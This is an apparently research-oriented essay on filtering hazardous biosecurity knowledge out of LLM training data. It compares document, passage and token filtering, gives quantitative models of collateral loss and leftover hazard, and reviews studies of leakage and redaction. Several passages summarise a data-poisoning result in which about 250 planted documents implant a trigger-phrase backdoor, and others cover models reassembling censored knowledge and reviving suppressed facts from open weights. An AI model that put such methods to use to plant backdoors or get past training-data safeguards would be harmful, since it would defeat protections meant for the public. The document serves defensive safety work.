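OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose weights anyone can download. According to the card, OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI does not disclose whether those filters remove sources, documents or passages, how much they removed, or how they detect harmful content.

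In a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI also cut its use of text from several biology-related datasets by about half. OpenAI made this cut by source, without judging individual documents. The researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They trained both in the same way to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not.

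Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but their result is weak evidence against document labels. Halving a dataset leaves the other half, and the same facts probably appear elsewhere in trillions of tokens of training data. The two models also differed in other ways, and Wallace and colleagues do not report whether o4-mini's data had been through the CBRN filters. If it had, the comparison does not measure those filters' effect.

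OpenAI's later descriptions of its filtering do not name the unit either. For GPT-5, it mentioned a combination of its moderation service and safety classifiers, which help keep out "harmful or sensitive content". The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which refers to a data processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information but does not mention weapons.

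OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU AI Act, gives slightly more detail. It says that OpenAI filtered text "for quality and safety", and that its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules and classifiers. To avoid pirated material, OpenAI filtered out web domains known for repeated copyright infringement, using a US government list as a guide. The summary does not specify the unit of filtering for any other content, including weapons-related text.

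O'Brien and colleagues made the same complaint about frontier developers in general in 2025, finding that none of those who mentioned such filtering said precisely what they had removed, how, or how much. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), co-author Stella Biderman called the companies "incredibly secretive" and blamed competition and worries about copyright. Public evidence therefore cannot establish that document filtering is standard practice for hazardous knowledge. Developers may be using it widely, or may be combining units in ways that nobody outside has tested.

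### How much harmless text the filter takes

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they are open about the result. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones. Its precision was 58% on documents from the WMDP collections, and 44% once the researchers added web pages. About a third of the labelled documents were hazardous, a far higher share than in a real corpus. Precision falls as hazardous documents become rarer, so it would probably be even lower on a real corpus.

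O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the corpus itself, but their thresholds allow a rough estimate. For one released model, they raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so the filter removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely hazardous than not. This filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist. If the classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed were harmless. The researchers left this model out of their main tests, so those tests do not show whether a filter that spares most of the harmless text still works.

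Random samples support the same conclusion. The documents that the weak filter removed from the late stage included a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged these documents. Most of the removals from question-and-answer forums looked like mistakes. The filter also removed translation exercises, perhaps because the researchers had trained the classifier only on English.

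Supporters of document labels can argue that precision hardly matters if a developer can discard a twelfth of the documents, most of them harmless, and lose only a point or two on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues tend to agree, having come to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They also expect better classifiers to remove far less.

That argument holds for general ability, because content on the web is repetitive and losing one report on oil prices does no harm. It is less convincing for sciences closely related to the hazard. The samples also included a review of the role of infections in Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and an article on combining antibiotics. A model that loses a large share of such texts might still answer school biology questions well but be a worse assistant to a doctor or a virologist, and the difference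 would hardly show in the published tests. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively. In Rathi and Radford's medical stand-in experiments, filtering tokens removed as much of the unwanted ability as the baseline, document filtering, and did less damage to other abilities.

Document length also matters. The totals reported by O'Brien and colleagues imply that the average document in their main corpus was about 1,200 tokens long, and that the average academic record in the late stage was under 400, about the size of an abstract. At that length a document label is nearly a passage label, and a wrong one wastes little text. The same classifier would process the 80,000-token thesis in about ten chunks, and the pipeline would discard all ten if one scored too high, even though the developer would already have a separate score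 for each.

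## Benign text lost and hazardous text left behind in long works

The choice of unit matters most in long works. A textbook that covers an entire microbiology course may contain only a few hazardous pages, and the developer has to remove the whole book, find and remove those pages, or leave them in.

### Collateral loss and leftover hazard as sums

Number the documents in a corpus i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Document i is Lᵢ tokens long, and a share hᵢ of those tokens is hazardous. Let rᵢ be 1 if the developer removes the document and 0 if they keep it. Then:

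collateral loss = Σ rᵢ (1 − hᵢ) Lᵢ

leftover hazard = Σ (1 − rᵢ) hᵢ Lᵢ

Because both sums count tokens, wrongly removing one harmless 300,000-token book costs as much as wrongly removing a thousand 300-token pages.

The same sums apply to every unit. With source labels, r must be the same for all documents from one source. With passage labels, i indexes the passages, and r can vary within a document.

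A developer usually has to trade collateral loss against leftover hazard. If they would give up λ harmless tokens to remove one hazardous token, they want to minimise the collateral loss plus λ times the leftover hazard. They should therefore drop a document if its hazardous share is above 1/(1 + λ). A 300,000-token textbook with 10,000 hazardous tokens has a hazardous share of one-thirtieth, so dropping it makes sense only if λ is more than 29.

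If the labels are perfect, finer units can never do worse by this measure. A passage rule can remove exactly the same tokens as any document rule by applying the decision for each document to every passage in it. It can also do better, by keeping harmless passages from a dropped book or removing hazardous ones from a book that is kept. It gains nothing only when the same decision is right for every passage in a document. For the same reason, document labels can't do worse than source labels.

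Label errors break this guarantee, because the rule that is best with perfect knowledge may not be best with a labeller's guesses. Suppose a book has ten hazardous passages and the labeller recognises each with 90% probability, independently of the others. A developer who removes only the flagged passages leaves one of the ten on average, while one who drops the whole book if any passage is flagged would keep it only if the labeller missed all ten, a chance of one in ten billion.

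False alarms add up in the same way. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, a harmless book with 300 passages has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer who drops every book with a flagged passage would lose nearly all harmless books of that length, while one who removes only the flagged passages would lose about three passages from each. With the same imperfect labeller, dropping whole books therefore removes more of the hazardous text but also far more harmless text.

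### A thousand textbooks

A hypothetical publisher has 1,000 textbooks of 300,000 tokens each. One hundred of them each contain 10,000 hazardous tokens, so 1 million of the publisher's 300 million tokens are hazardous.

| What the developer removes | Harmless tokens lost | Hazardous tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| All the publisher's books | 299 million | 0 |
| The 100 books with hazardous text | 29 million | 0 |
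| Labelled passages, at 90% recall and 80% precision | 0.225 million | 0.1 million |

In the last row, the labeller finds 900,000 of the hazardous tokens. These make up 80% of everything removed, so the developer removes 1.125 million tokens, of which 225,000 are harmless.

Passage labels would save harmless text even with an imprecise labeller. At the same recall, precision would have to fall to about 3% before they lost as much as dropping the 100 books. Passage labels do worse on leftover hazardous text, but this comparison favours document labels because it assumes that the developer identifies all 100 books correctly. If the developer misses ten, document labels leave the same 100,000 hazardous tokens as passage labels and still lose 26.1 million harmless ones. However, those 100,000 tokens would be ten complete accounts, whereas passage labels might leave about 1,000 tokens in each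 of 100 books.

These results depend on how the hazardous text is spread. Suppose the same million hazardous tokens were split evenly among four specialised books. Dropping those books would lose only 200,000 harmless tokens and leave no hazardous ones, which is better on both counts than the imperfect passage labels. Supporters of document labels can therefore accept the argument about perfect labels and still prefer documents, if they think most hazardous text appears in works largely devoted to it.

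### How medical text is spread through web pages

The best available measurement of this kind comes from Rathi and Radford, who counted the medical tokens in each document of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. About 23% of documents had none, 37% were more than 10% medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some medical text, but no more than a tenth of their length. A document filter handles this last group badly, because keeping them leaves medical text in the corpus and removing them discards mostly harmless text.

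Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter's token-level precision was about 50%. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on test documents, so most of the non-medical tokens were probably flagged because the filter labeled whole documents, not because it misclassified them.

The 23% figure is probably too low, because the token classifier behind these counts disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and a single false alarm removes a document from the group with no medical text. The definition of medicine also left out public health, epidemiology and psychiatry, so some of the "harmless" half of a flagged document may cover closely related subjects. More importantly for long works, the figures combine documents of every length, so they can't show whether a textbook has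 the same mixture as a web page.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared its own method with two baselines, a document filter and a token filter, applied to the same corpus. For the largest models, with about a billion parameters, each filter removed 20% of the tokens. The document filter dropped the documents that were most medical, while the token filter removed individual tokens. Compared with an unfiltered model, loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27 with document filtering and by 3.04 with token filtering. A higher loss means that the model gave those answers a lower probability. A likely explanation is that much of what the document filter removed was harmless text in medical documents, while medical text in other documents stayed in the corpus.

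Token filtering also did more damage to biology, the neighbouring field that the researchers wanted to preserve. Loss on biology questions rose by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering, and under both methods the damage to medicine was about three times the damage to biology. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less damage to biology, because they compared filters that did equal damage to medicine. To match the token filter on medicine, Glarou and Jaggi would have had to drop more documents, and they point out that dropping more also removes more of the knowledge worth keeping.

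### Why document rules misjudge long works

Rules that count suspicious terms tend to flag documents for being long. Suppose that blocklist terms turn up by chance in harmless text once every 50,000 tokens on average, and that the filter removes any document with at least two, as the Deep Ignorance blocklist did when used alone. If the terms occur independently, the number in a document of L tokens follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = L/50,000, and the chance of two or more is 1 − (1 + m)e⁻ᵐ.

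A 1,000-token page has a mean of 0.02 and about a 0.02% chance of removal, while a 200,000-token book has a mean of 4 and a 91% chance. The veterinary thesis, at 80,000 tokens, would have a nearly 50% chance of removal even if its author had never done the hazardous work. Terms cluster by subject in a real corpus, so the exact figures would differ, but a longer text would still have more chances to trigger the rule.

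The developer could correct for length by counting terms per 1,000 tokens or by averaging a classifier's score over the whole document, but averaging hides short passages. Suppose a classifier scores the hazardous text in one of the 100 textbooks at 0.9 and everything else in the book at 0.01. The book's average is about 0.04. An ordinary virology textbook that scores 0.05 on every page would have a higher average, so a threshold low enough to catch the first book would also remove the second.

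Classifiers also have a limited input length. If the pipeline gives the classifier only the beginning of each document, a limit of 8,192 tokens covers about a tenth of the thesis and less than 3% of a 300,000-token textbook. The classifiers that Rathi and Radford trained have a 1,024-token limit, which would cover little more than 1% of the thesis. With either limit, the classifier would mostly receive the thesis's acknowledgements, table of contents and introduction, and none of chapter five.

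O'Brien and colleagues avoided both problems by rejecting a document if even one chunk scores high, but this rule makes rejection depend on length again. A 300,000-token textbook fills 37 chunks. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the pipeline rejects 31% of harmless textbooks but only 1% of harmless pages that fit into one chunk. At an error rate of 5%, it rejects 85% of the textbooks. The first stage of the pipeline would do little to protect these books, because a long book on almost any biological subject is likely to contain two blocklist terms.

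The Deep Ignorance experiments could hardly have exposed this problem, because neither training stage included a collection of books. The filtered models' good general scores are therefore weak evidence that the same pipeline would be safe to run on one.

### What word lists removed from the web

The developers of C4 applied an even stricter count rule, dropping every page with at least one word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without this step. The step removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (just under 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed. Some of this gap may exist because pages with sexual content tend to be long, but a one-word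 rule would remove long pages more often than short ones whatever their subject.

The list removed much text that it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. In a sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

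The losses were also uneven. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora. A list of biological terms would probably cause equally uneven losses, heaviest in infectious-disease medicine and vaccine research, where harmless work uses the same vocabulary as hazardous work.

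In a later study, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier measured how many mentions of named people each of seven filters removed from five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each. They applied two word lists and three toxicity classifiers sentence by sentence. A list that they trace to C4 removed about 2.6% of the mentions overall, far below the 21% of tokens that C4 lost when its developers dropped whole pages. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different crawls and count different things, but the formulas predict a gap in this direction.

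The losses were still uneven with smaller units. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One toxicity classifier also flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged, so developers who use the same unit may still remove quite different text.

The two remaining filters in the experiment scored whole documents for quality, measured as resemblance either to Wikipedia or to web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Wikipedia filter removed about 15% of all sentences but left more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit filter removed 45% of all sentences and left 69% of the flagged ones. Deleting sentences at random would have left about 85% and 55% of the flagged sentences, so both filters were worse than chance at removing harmful text. Hazardous scientific writing might be even more likely to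 survive such a filter, because a carefully written thesis looks like the text that developers want more of.

### Splitting books into chapters

A developer who finds books too large a unit and passages too hard to label could store each chapter as a separate document. Suppose each of the invented textbooks has ten chapters of 30,000 tokens. If each book's hazardous text is all in one chapter, dropping the 100 affected chapters loses 2 million harmless tokens, compared with 29 million for dropping the books. If the hazardous text is spread over two chapters per book, the loss is 5 million. If every chapter has some, the loss is 29 million, the same as for dropping the books.

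Labelling by chapter also reduces the errors that come from length. In the earlier example, a harmless 200,000-token book had a 91% chance of containing two blocklist terms. If the developer splits it into ten equal chapters, each has about a 6% chance, so the expected loss falls from 91% of the text to 6%. A chapter still gives the labeller plenty of context and usually has a distinct subject. Labelling by chapter takes ten decisions per book instead of the hundreds that passage labels require.

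The main weakness of labeling chapters separately is that the classifier may miss hazardous material repeated elsewhere in the book. Textbooks preview material in their introductions and return to it in summaries and exercises, much as the last chapter of the thesis restates a result from chapter five. The developer could reduce this risk without removing the whole book by recording which chapters belong together and, once the classifier flags one, applying a lower threshold to the others.

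Chapters are also hard to find in a prepared corpus. C4's cleaning rules deleted most headings, and scanning software may garble headings in old books. Fixed-length chunks don't need headings, but a boundary may cut a hazardous passage in two and leave neither half suspicious enough to flag. Overlapping chunks would help, but would require scoring some text twice.

Developers also can't avoid the problem by leaving out book collections. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent archive contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website, and that the 25 largest sites also included open-access journal publishers and Scribd, a platform for books and documents. Many of the patents are scans of paper originals, and Google had machine-translated some from other languages. Scanning errors often change spellings or drop whole words, so searching every page for exact blocklist terms can still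 miss a hazardous patent.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how weapons-relevant text is spread through long works. Rathi and Radford measured medicine, and the C4 audit concerned offensive language. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using papers that carry one label each, and those labels don't show which parts of a paper are hazardous. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a few documents, but even if it does, the hazardous part of each could be a paragraph or the whole text.

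Developers have published little useful information on this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact content" before training a language model. It names personal data and sexual material as targets and leaves harm-specific detection for future work.

A useful study would have experts mark every hazardous passage in a sample of textbooks, theses, patents and papers. For each kind of work, the researchers would report the length, the share of the text that is hazardous, the number of separate hazardous passages and the number of chapters that contain them. The sample would need to include works that existing filters had passed, because flagged works can't show how much hazardous text the filters missed. Hazardous works are presumably rare, so a random sample might contain almost none. The researchers could take more works from fields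 where hazardous text is more likely, then weight the results to match the corpus.

Publishing the marked passages would be dangerous, but the researchers could release the totals. Developers could use a table of hazardous shares and chapter counts to judge whether their textbooks resemble the hundred mixed books or the four specialised ones, and it would barely help anyone looking for the passages.

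## Whether leftover fragments are enough to teach a capability

A filter may miss complete hazardous accounts or only scraps, as in the example of the thousand textbooks. If scraps are enough to teach a capability, a document filter that lets lightly contaminated pages through will fail, and so will a passage filter with mediocre recall. If they aren't, a developer can keep a book that contains a stray hazardous sentence.

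### French from an English corpus

The best-known case of a model learning from fragments was an accident. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had removed non-English web pages from its training corpus, which in effect made French a forget domain and the document the unit, but English pages that quoted some French stayed in. When they tested translation anyway, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores surprised the researchers, who ran a language detector over the corpus and found only 10 megabytes of French, about 1/500 of what earlier work on learning translation without paired texts had typically used.

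GPT-2 was poor at translating French. Its score of 5 for translating into French is slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It did better translating into English because it could draw on its strong English, though the best comparable system scored 33.5. A model that has learned ordinary biology might likewise learn more from a hazardous fragment than one that knows no biology.

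Ten megabytes is also a lot of text, roughly 1.7 million words or fifteen to twenty novels, and a detector could easily miss short quotations. Later work on PaLM, a much larger Google model, suggests that such fragments help a model learn to translate. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports that 1.4% of PaLM's natural-language training examples contained two languages, and that the corpus included more than 30 million translation pairs. This text partly explained how well smaller models translated.

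A language is probably easy to learn from fragments. Most French sentences share the same common words and grammar, so thousands of unrelated quotations all teach the same skill. But a hazardous procedure depends on particular facts, and a sentence about one of them may contain nothing about the others. The French result therefore shows that a document filter can leave enough text to teach a broad skill, but not how many mentions of a specific fact are too many.

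### Influence within a document

Another argument for fine labels is that a few words in a document may do most of the teaching. Researchers can estimate this with influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if its training data had included one more copy of an example, without retraining it. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from the formula

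influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the training example z, and f is the quantity the researchers want to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around θ. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in f from adding one copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the estimated change from removing one. Large networks don't meet some of the formula's assumptions, so the researchers replace H with an approximation.

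The example z can be a single token. To support filtering tokens, Rathi and Radford cite the finding that tokens in the same document differ substantially in their influence on a model's output. But the most influential tokens may not be the ones that look hazardous. Their classifier flags tokens that carry medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that it might miss some highly influential tokens.

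These estimates are weak evidence on their own. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour correspondingly. Experiments that add or remove text and then train a model are more convincing.

### How many mentions a fact needs

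Recall doesn't appear to have a fixed threshold. A model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and get it wrong later, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a curve that depends on how often the model has seen the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, in checkpoints of the open model OLMo, the probability of recalling a fact rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. *LMEnt* (2025) also finds that models recall frequent facts better, but suggests that when a fact first appears in training and the wording used to refer to it may matter too.

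In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in a web corpus, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For models trained on the smaller corpus, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the question sets. The larger models memorised texts from fewer copies. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less, so adding harmless text seems to reduce what a model learns from leaked text.

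How much information can be extracted from a model also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus filled in a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy after 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the name. If hazardous facts behave similarly, an expert who already knows most of a subject could get more from a model trained on leftover fragments than a novice could.

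Varied wording may make a leak worse. When the training data held many copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled details from a name alone more accurately if the copies were paraphrases rather than exact repeats. Removing exact duplicates from a corpus would not remove such paraphrases.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied finished models over a much wider range of sizes. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

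quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues suggest that each fact leaves a signal that grows with repetition, while other facts stored in the same network create interference. A larger network has less interference, so it can recall a fainter signal.

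In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in the literature raised it by about 0.08 across families. At those rates, a model with 2.3 times as many parameters would compensate for the loss of 90% of the literature on a topic, which is discouraging for anyone relying on a filter with 90% recall. But Smith and colleagues compared topics and didn't remove any text, and a larger literature contains more distinct facts as well as more repetitions of each. Removing 90% of the mentions of one fact could therefore reduce a model's ability to recall it considerably more than this calculation implies.

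Another experiment suggests that the number of leaked documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents designed to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 taught the behaviour to models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

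This seems to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so the model learns nothing from ordinary text that competes with it. Facts about a person or a microbe resemble many other facts and are probably easier to confuse. Printing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, so 250 shouldn't be taken as a safe limit for hazardous passages. The practical concern is that a filter with constant recall lets through more hazardous documents in total as the corpus grows.

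### Leaks in a medical filter

Rathi and Radford tested leaks more directly, using medicine as the forget domain and models of up to 521 million parameters. In one experiment they took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped some of them at random, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless tokens as medical. If the classifier is right on a share a of tokens and the researchers flip a share r of the labels, the error rate is

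1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier initially mislabeled 11% of tokens, and flipping 5% of the labels would raise that to about 15%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown on medical text. At high error rates, further errors made little difference. The loss of effectiveness must come mostly from medical tokens that were let back in when their labels were flipped, since hiding harmless tokens doesn't teach a model medicine.

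This is the strongest evidence that small leaks matter, though it concerns only the finest unit. It suggests that a developer with a good classifier gains a lot from improving it further, while slightly improving a bad one helps little. But random flips scatter leaked tokens across every medical topic, whereas real classifiers make errors in clusters, for example by missing an unusual subfield or badly scanned pages. A clustered leak might teach the model one topic thoroughly and nothing else in the forget domain. This would barely change the average loss on medical text, but for a real hazard it could be worse than a scattered leak.

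Rathi and Radford also varied when filtering began. Starting 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. By then the model had trained on all the medical text in the first 40% of its data, which is far more than a few stray passages. Filtering only near the end of training was also far worse than filtering throughout.

Wei and colleagues found that the effect of early exposure could fade. When they planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. When they planted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the texts were spread over the whole run. The two studies measured different things, and both results could hold if early text gives a model a lasting general grasp of a field while specific details fade without repetition. In that case, a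 developer would need to filter early training data to keep out the general skill and late training data to keep out the details.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes anything remotely suspicious. Rathi and Radford argue that this would remove nearly all of the forget domain and most of the neighbouring text, but that a large enough model could learn the neighbouring subjects from what was left. When they lowered the threshold, their larger models came closer to performing poorly on medicine and well elsewhere. However, more aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything. They ran this test with their best classifier at different thresholds, so it is only indirect evidence about poor classifiers, which may miss some hazardous text at any usable threshold.

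### Larger models

The argument for low thresholds relies on large models being able to learn a subject from relatively little text. That ability could also help them learn the forget domain from whatever the filter missed.

So far, larger filtered models trained on more leaked text have not caught up with unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford found that the gap on medical text widened as they scaled up, and the slowdown reached 7,000-fold for their largest token-filtered model. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest, at 1.8 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 30 times as many leaked medical tokens as the smallest, at 61 million.

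Filtered models can keep learning even as the slowdown grows. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^(−p), where C is training compute, and the filtered model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−q), with q smaller than p. An unfiltered model then needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match the filtered one, so the slowdown grows as C^(1 − q/p). If q were half of p, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. But the filtered model's loss would still fall, so a developer who trained a large enough model on the filtered corpus might eventually reach a level of ability that the filter was meant to prevent.

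Rathi and Radford raise the more serious possibility that the trend reverses. They worry that very large models might acquire dangerous capabilities from a few samples that slip through, and call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. They add that such models could learn from a few examples in the prompt, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues had already measured. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help in that case, because the model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar topic, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This helps little with open-weight models, which anyone can run without monitoring.

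Some results on inference support the worry. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from hints in different training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts about fictitious chatbots from earlier training to infer which of them had produced new examples. GPT-4o showed this ability for only some of the behaviours tested, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

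If a larger model can combine hints that a smaller one can't, a filter that worked on the smaller model may fail on the larger. But combining clues is much easier when they make up the entire fine-tuning set than when a few are scattered through trillions of tokens. The model in the city experiment also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to identify it. Inferring a laboratory detail that appears nowhere in the corpus would be harder.

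### Recalling a fact and carrying out a task

Most of this research tests whether a model can recall a fact or predict a piece of text. Developers who filter hazardous knowledge usually worry more about tasks with many steps, and a fragment may supply one step without the others.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model knows each with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 50%, the model knows all ten steps about 0.1% of the time. At 90%, it knows them all 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A small leak may therefore matter much more when the model already knows most of the steps than when it knows few, where the leak may have almost no effect on the task. Real steps are not independent, and a competent user could supply some of them, but a test of single facts can still be a poor indication of what the model can do.

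Suppose all hundred hazardous books in the textbook example describe the same ten-step procedure. A document filter that misses ten books leaves ten copies of every step, together and in order. A passage filter that misses a tenth of the hazardous passages at random also leaves about ten copies of each step, but they are scattered among the books. If recall of a single fact depends mainly on how often it appears, the two filters are about equally good at preventing it. If the passage filter's errors are systematic, it may instead leave a hundred copies of one step and none of the others.

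Scattered steps may also lose their link to the task. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. So a leftover sentence that gives a quantity without naming the procedure might do little to help a model answer someone who asks about the procedure by name.

The planted texts of Wei and colleagues also suggest that leftover fragments may not be enough to teach a capability. Models that had memorised some questions from a test mostly did no better on unseen questions from the same test. On one test of what pronouns refer to, they did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on unseen questions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always failed to use them correctly. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure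 and social media. The models were small, though, and neither study tested a practical task with several steps.

### An experiment with planted passages

Researchers could settle much of this by training models of different sizes on a known number of planted passages. They would invent a harmless skill that appears nowhere in ordinary text, such as a ten-step procedure for a fictional instrument, and write many differently worded passages about it. Some models would train on complete accounts, and others on the same number of tokens split into single steps inside long, unrelated documents. The number of passages might range from one to several thousand, and the models from 1 billion parameters to the largest the researchers could afford.

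Existing studies provide much of the method for a new one. Wei and colleagues planted all their material in the same training run and found little interference between different kinds of text, so one model could learn many invented skills, each planted a different number of times. But they inserted each text as a separate document, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues went up to 13 billion but tested a much simpler behaviour. A new study would also need at least two corpus sizes for each model, to separate the effect of the number of passages from that of their share of the corpus.

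The researchers should test separately whether a model can recall each step and whether it can carry out the whole procedure on a new case, then repeat both tests after a little further training. A model can fail every question about a fact and still retain a trace of it. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), training made a statement of each fact more likely, and models that could no longer answer questions about a fact typically kept 69% of that increase. Someone with access to the weights might be able to revive such knowledge with less text than it would take to teach it from scratch.

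If even the largest models can't learn a procedure from passages that each give a single step, a developer can tolerate lightly contaminated documents and concentrate on finding complete accounts. If models can learn it this way, and the number of passages they need stays constant across model sizes, the developer can set a fixed limit on how many the filter may miss. If models need 250 passages, for example, a filter with 90% recall would be adequate for a corpus containing fewer than 2,500. If the number falls as models grow, a filter that was good enough for one model may be too weak for the next, and the developer will have to keep improving its recall.

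## Ways of redacting a passage and their effects on the model

Redaction keeps the harmless text around a hazardous passage, but later sentences may refer back to the passage or repeat part of it. These clues matter if a few stray fragments can teach a model a capability. Dropping the whole document removes them, along with the harmless text.

### Five treatments of one paragraph

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning a particular baking technique, and the corpus contains this invented paragraph:

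> Rye loaves from the village bakery stay fresh for nine days. The night before baking, the baker scalds a fifth of the flour with boiling water, which lets the dough hold more moisture. Because of the extra water, the loaves need an hour longer in the oven than wheat bread.

The hazard label covers the middle sentence. The table compares five ways of treating it.

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it can still learn or infer |
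|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | All three sentences | That scalded flour goes with a wetter dough and a longer bake |
| Placeholder | The first and last sentences, with a placeholder for each token between them | That about 25 tokens are missing and probably had to do with extra water |
| Cutting | The first and last sentences, joined together | That the dough holds extra water, for no stated reason |
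| Summary | "The baker prepares some of the flour the day before" in place of the middle sentence | The timing, and that the preparation adds water |
| Rewriting | "Rye bread from the village bakery keeps for over a week and takes longer to bake than wheat bread" | Almost nothing about the technique |

With loss masking, the developer still trains the model to predict "Because of the extra water". The model can predict those words better if it uses the sentence before them, so training encourages it to learn what scalding does to dough. Rathi and Radford see this as the method's drawback. The model gets coherent text to read, but it may develop an internal representation of the subject that the developer wanted to hide.

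When Rathi and Radford used placeholders, they left them out of the training signal too, so their models did not learn to produce placeholders or to guess where one belongs. The number of placeholders still shows the length of the missing passage, although a developer could hide this by using a single placeholder for the whole passage.

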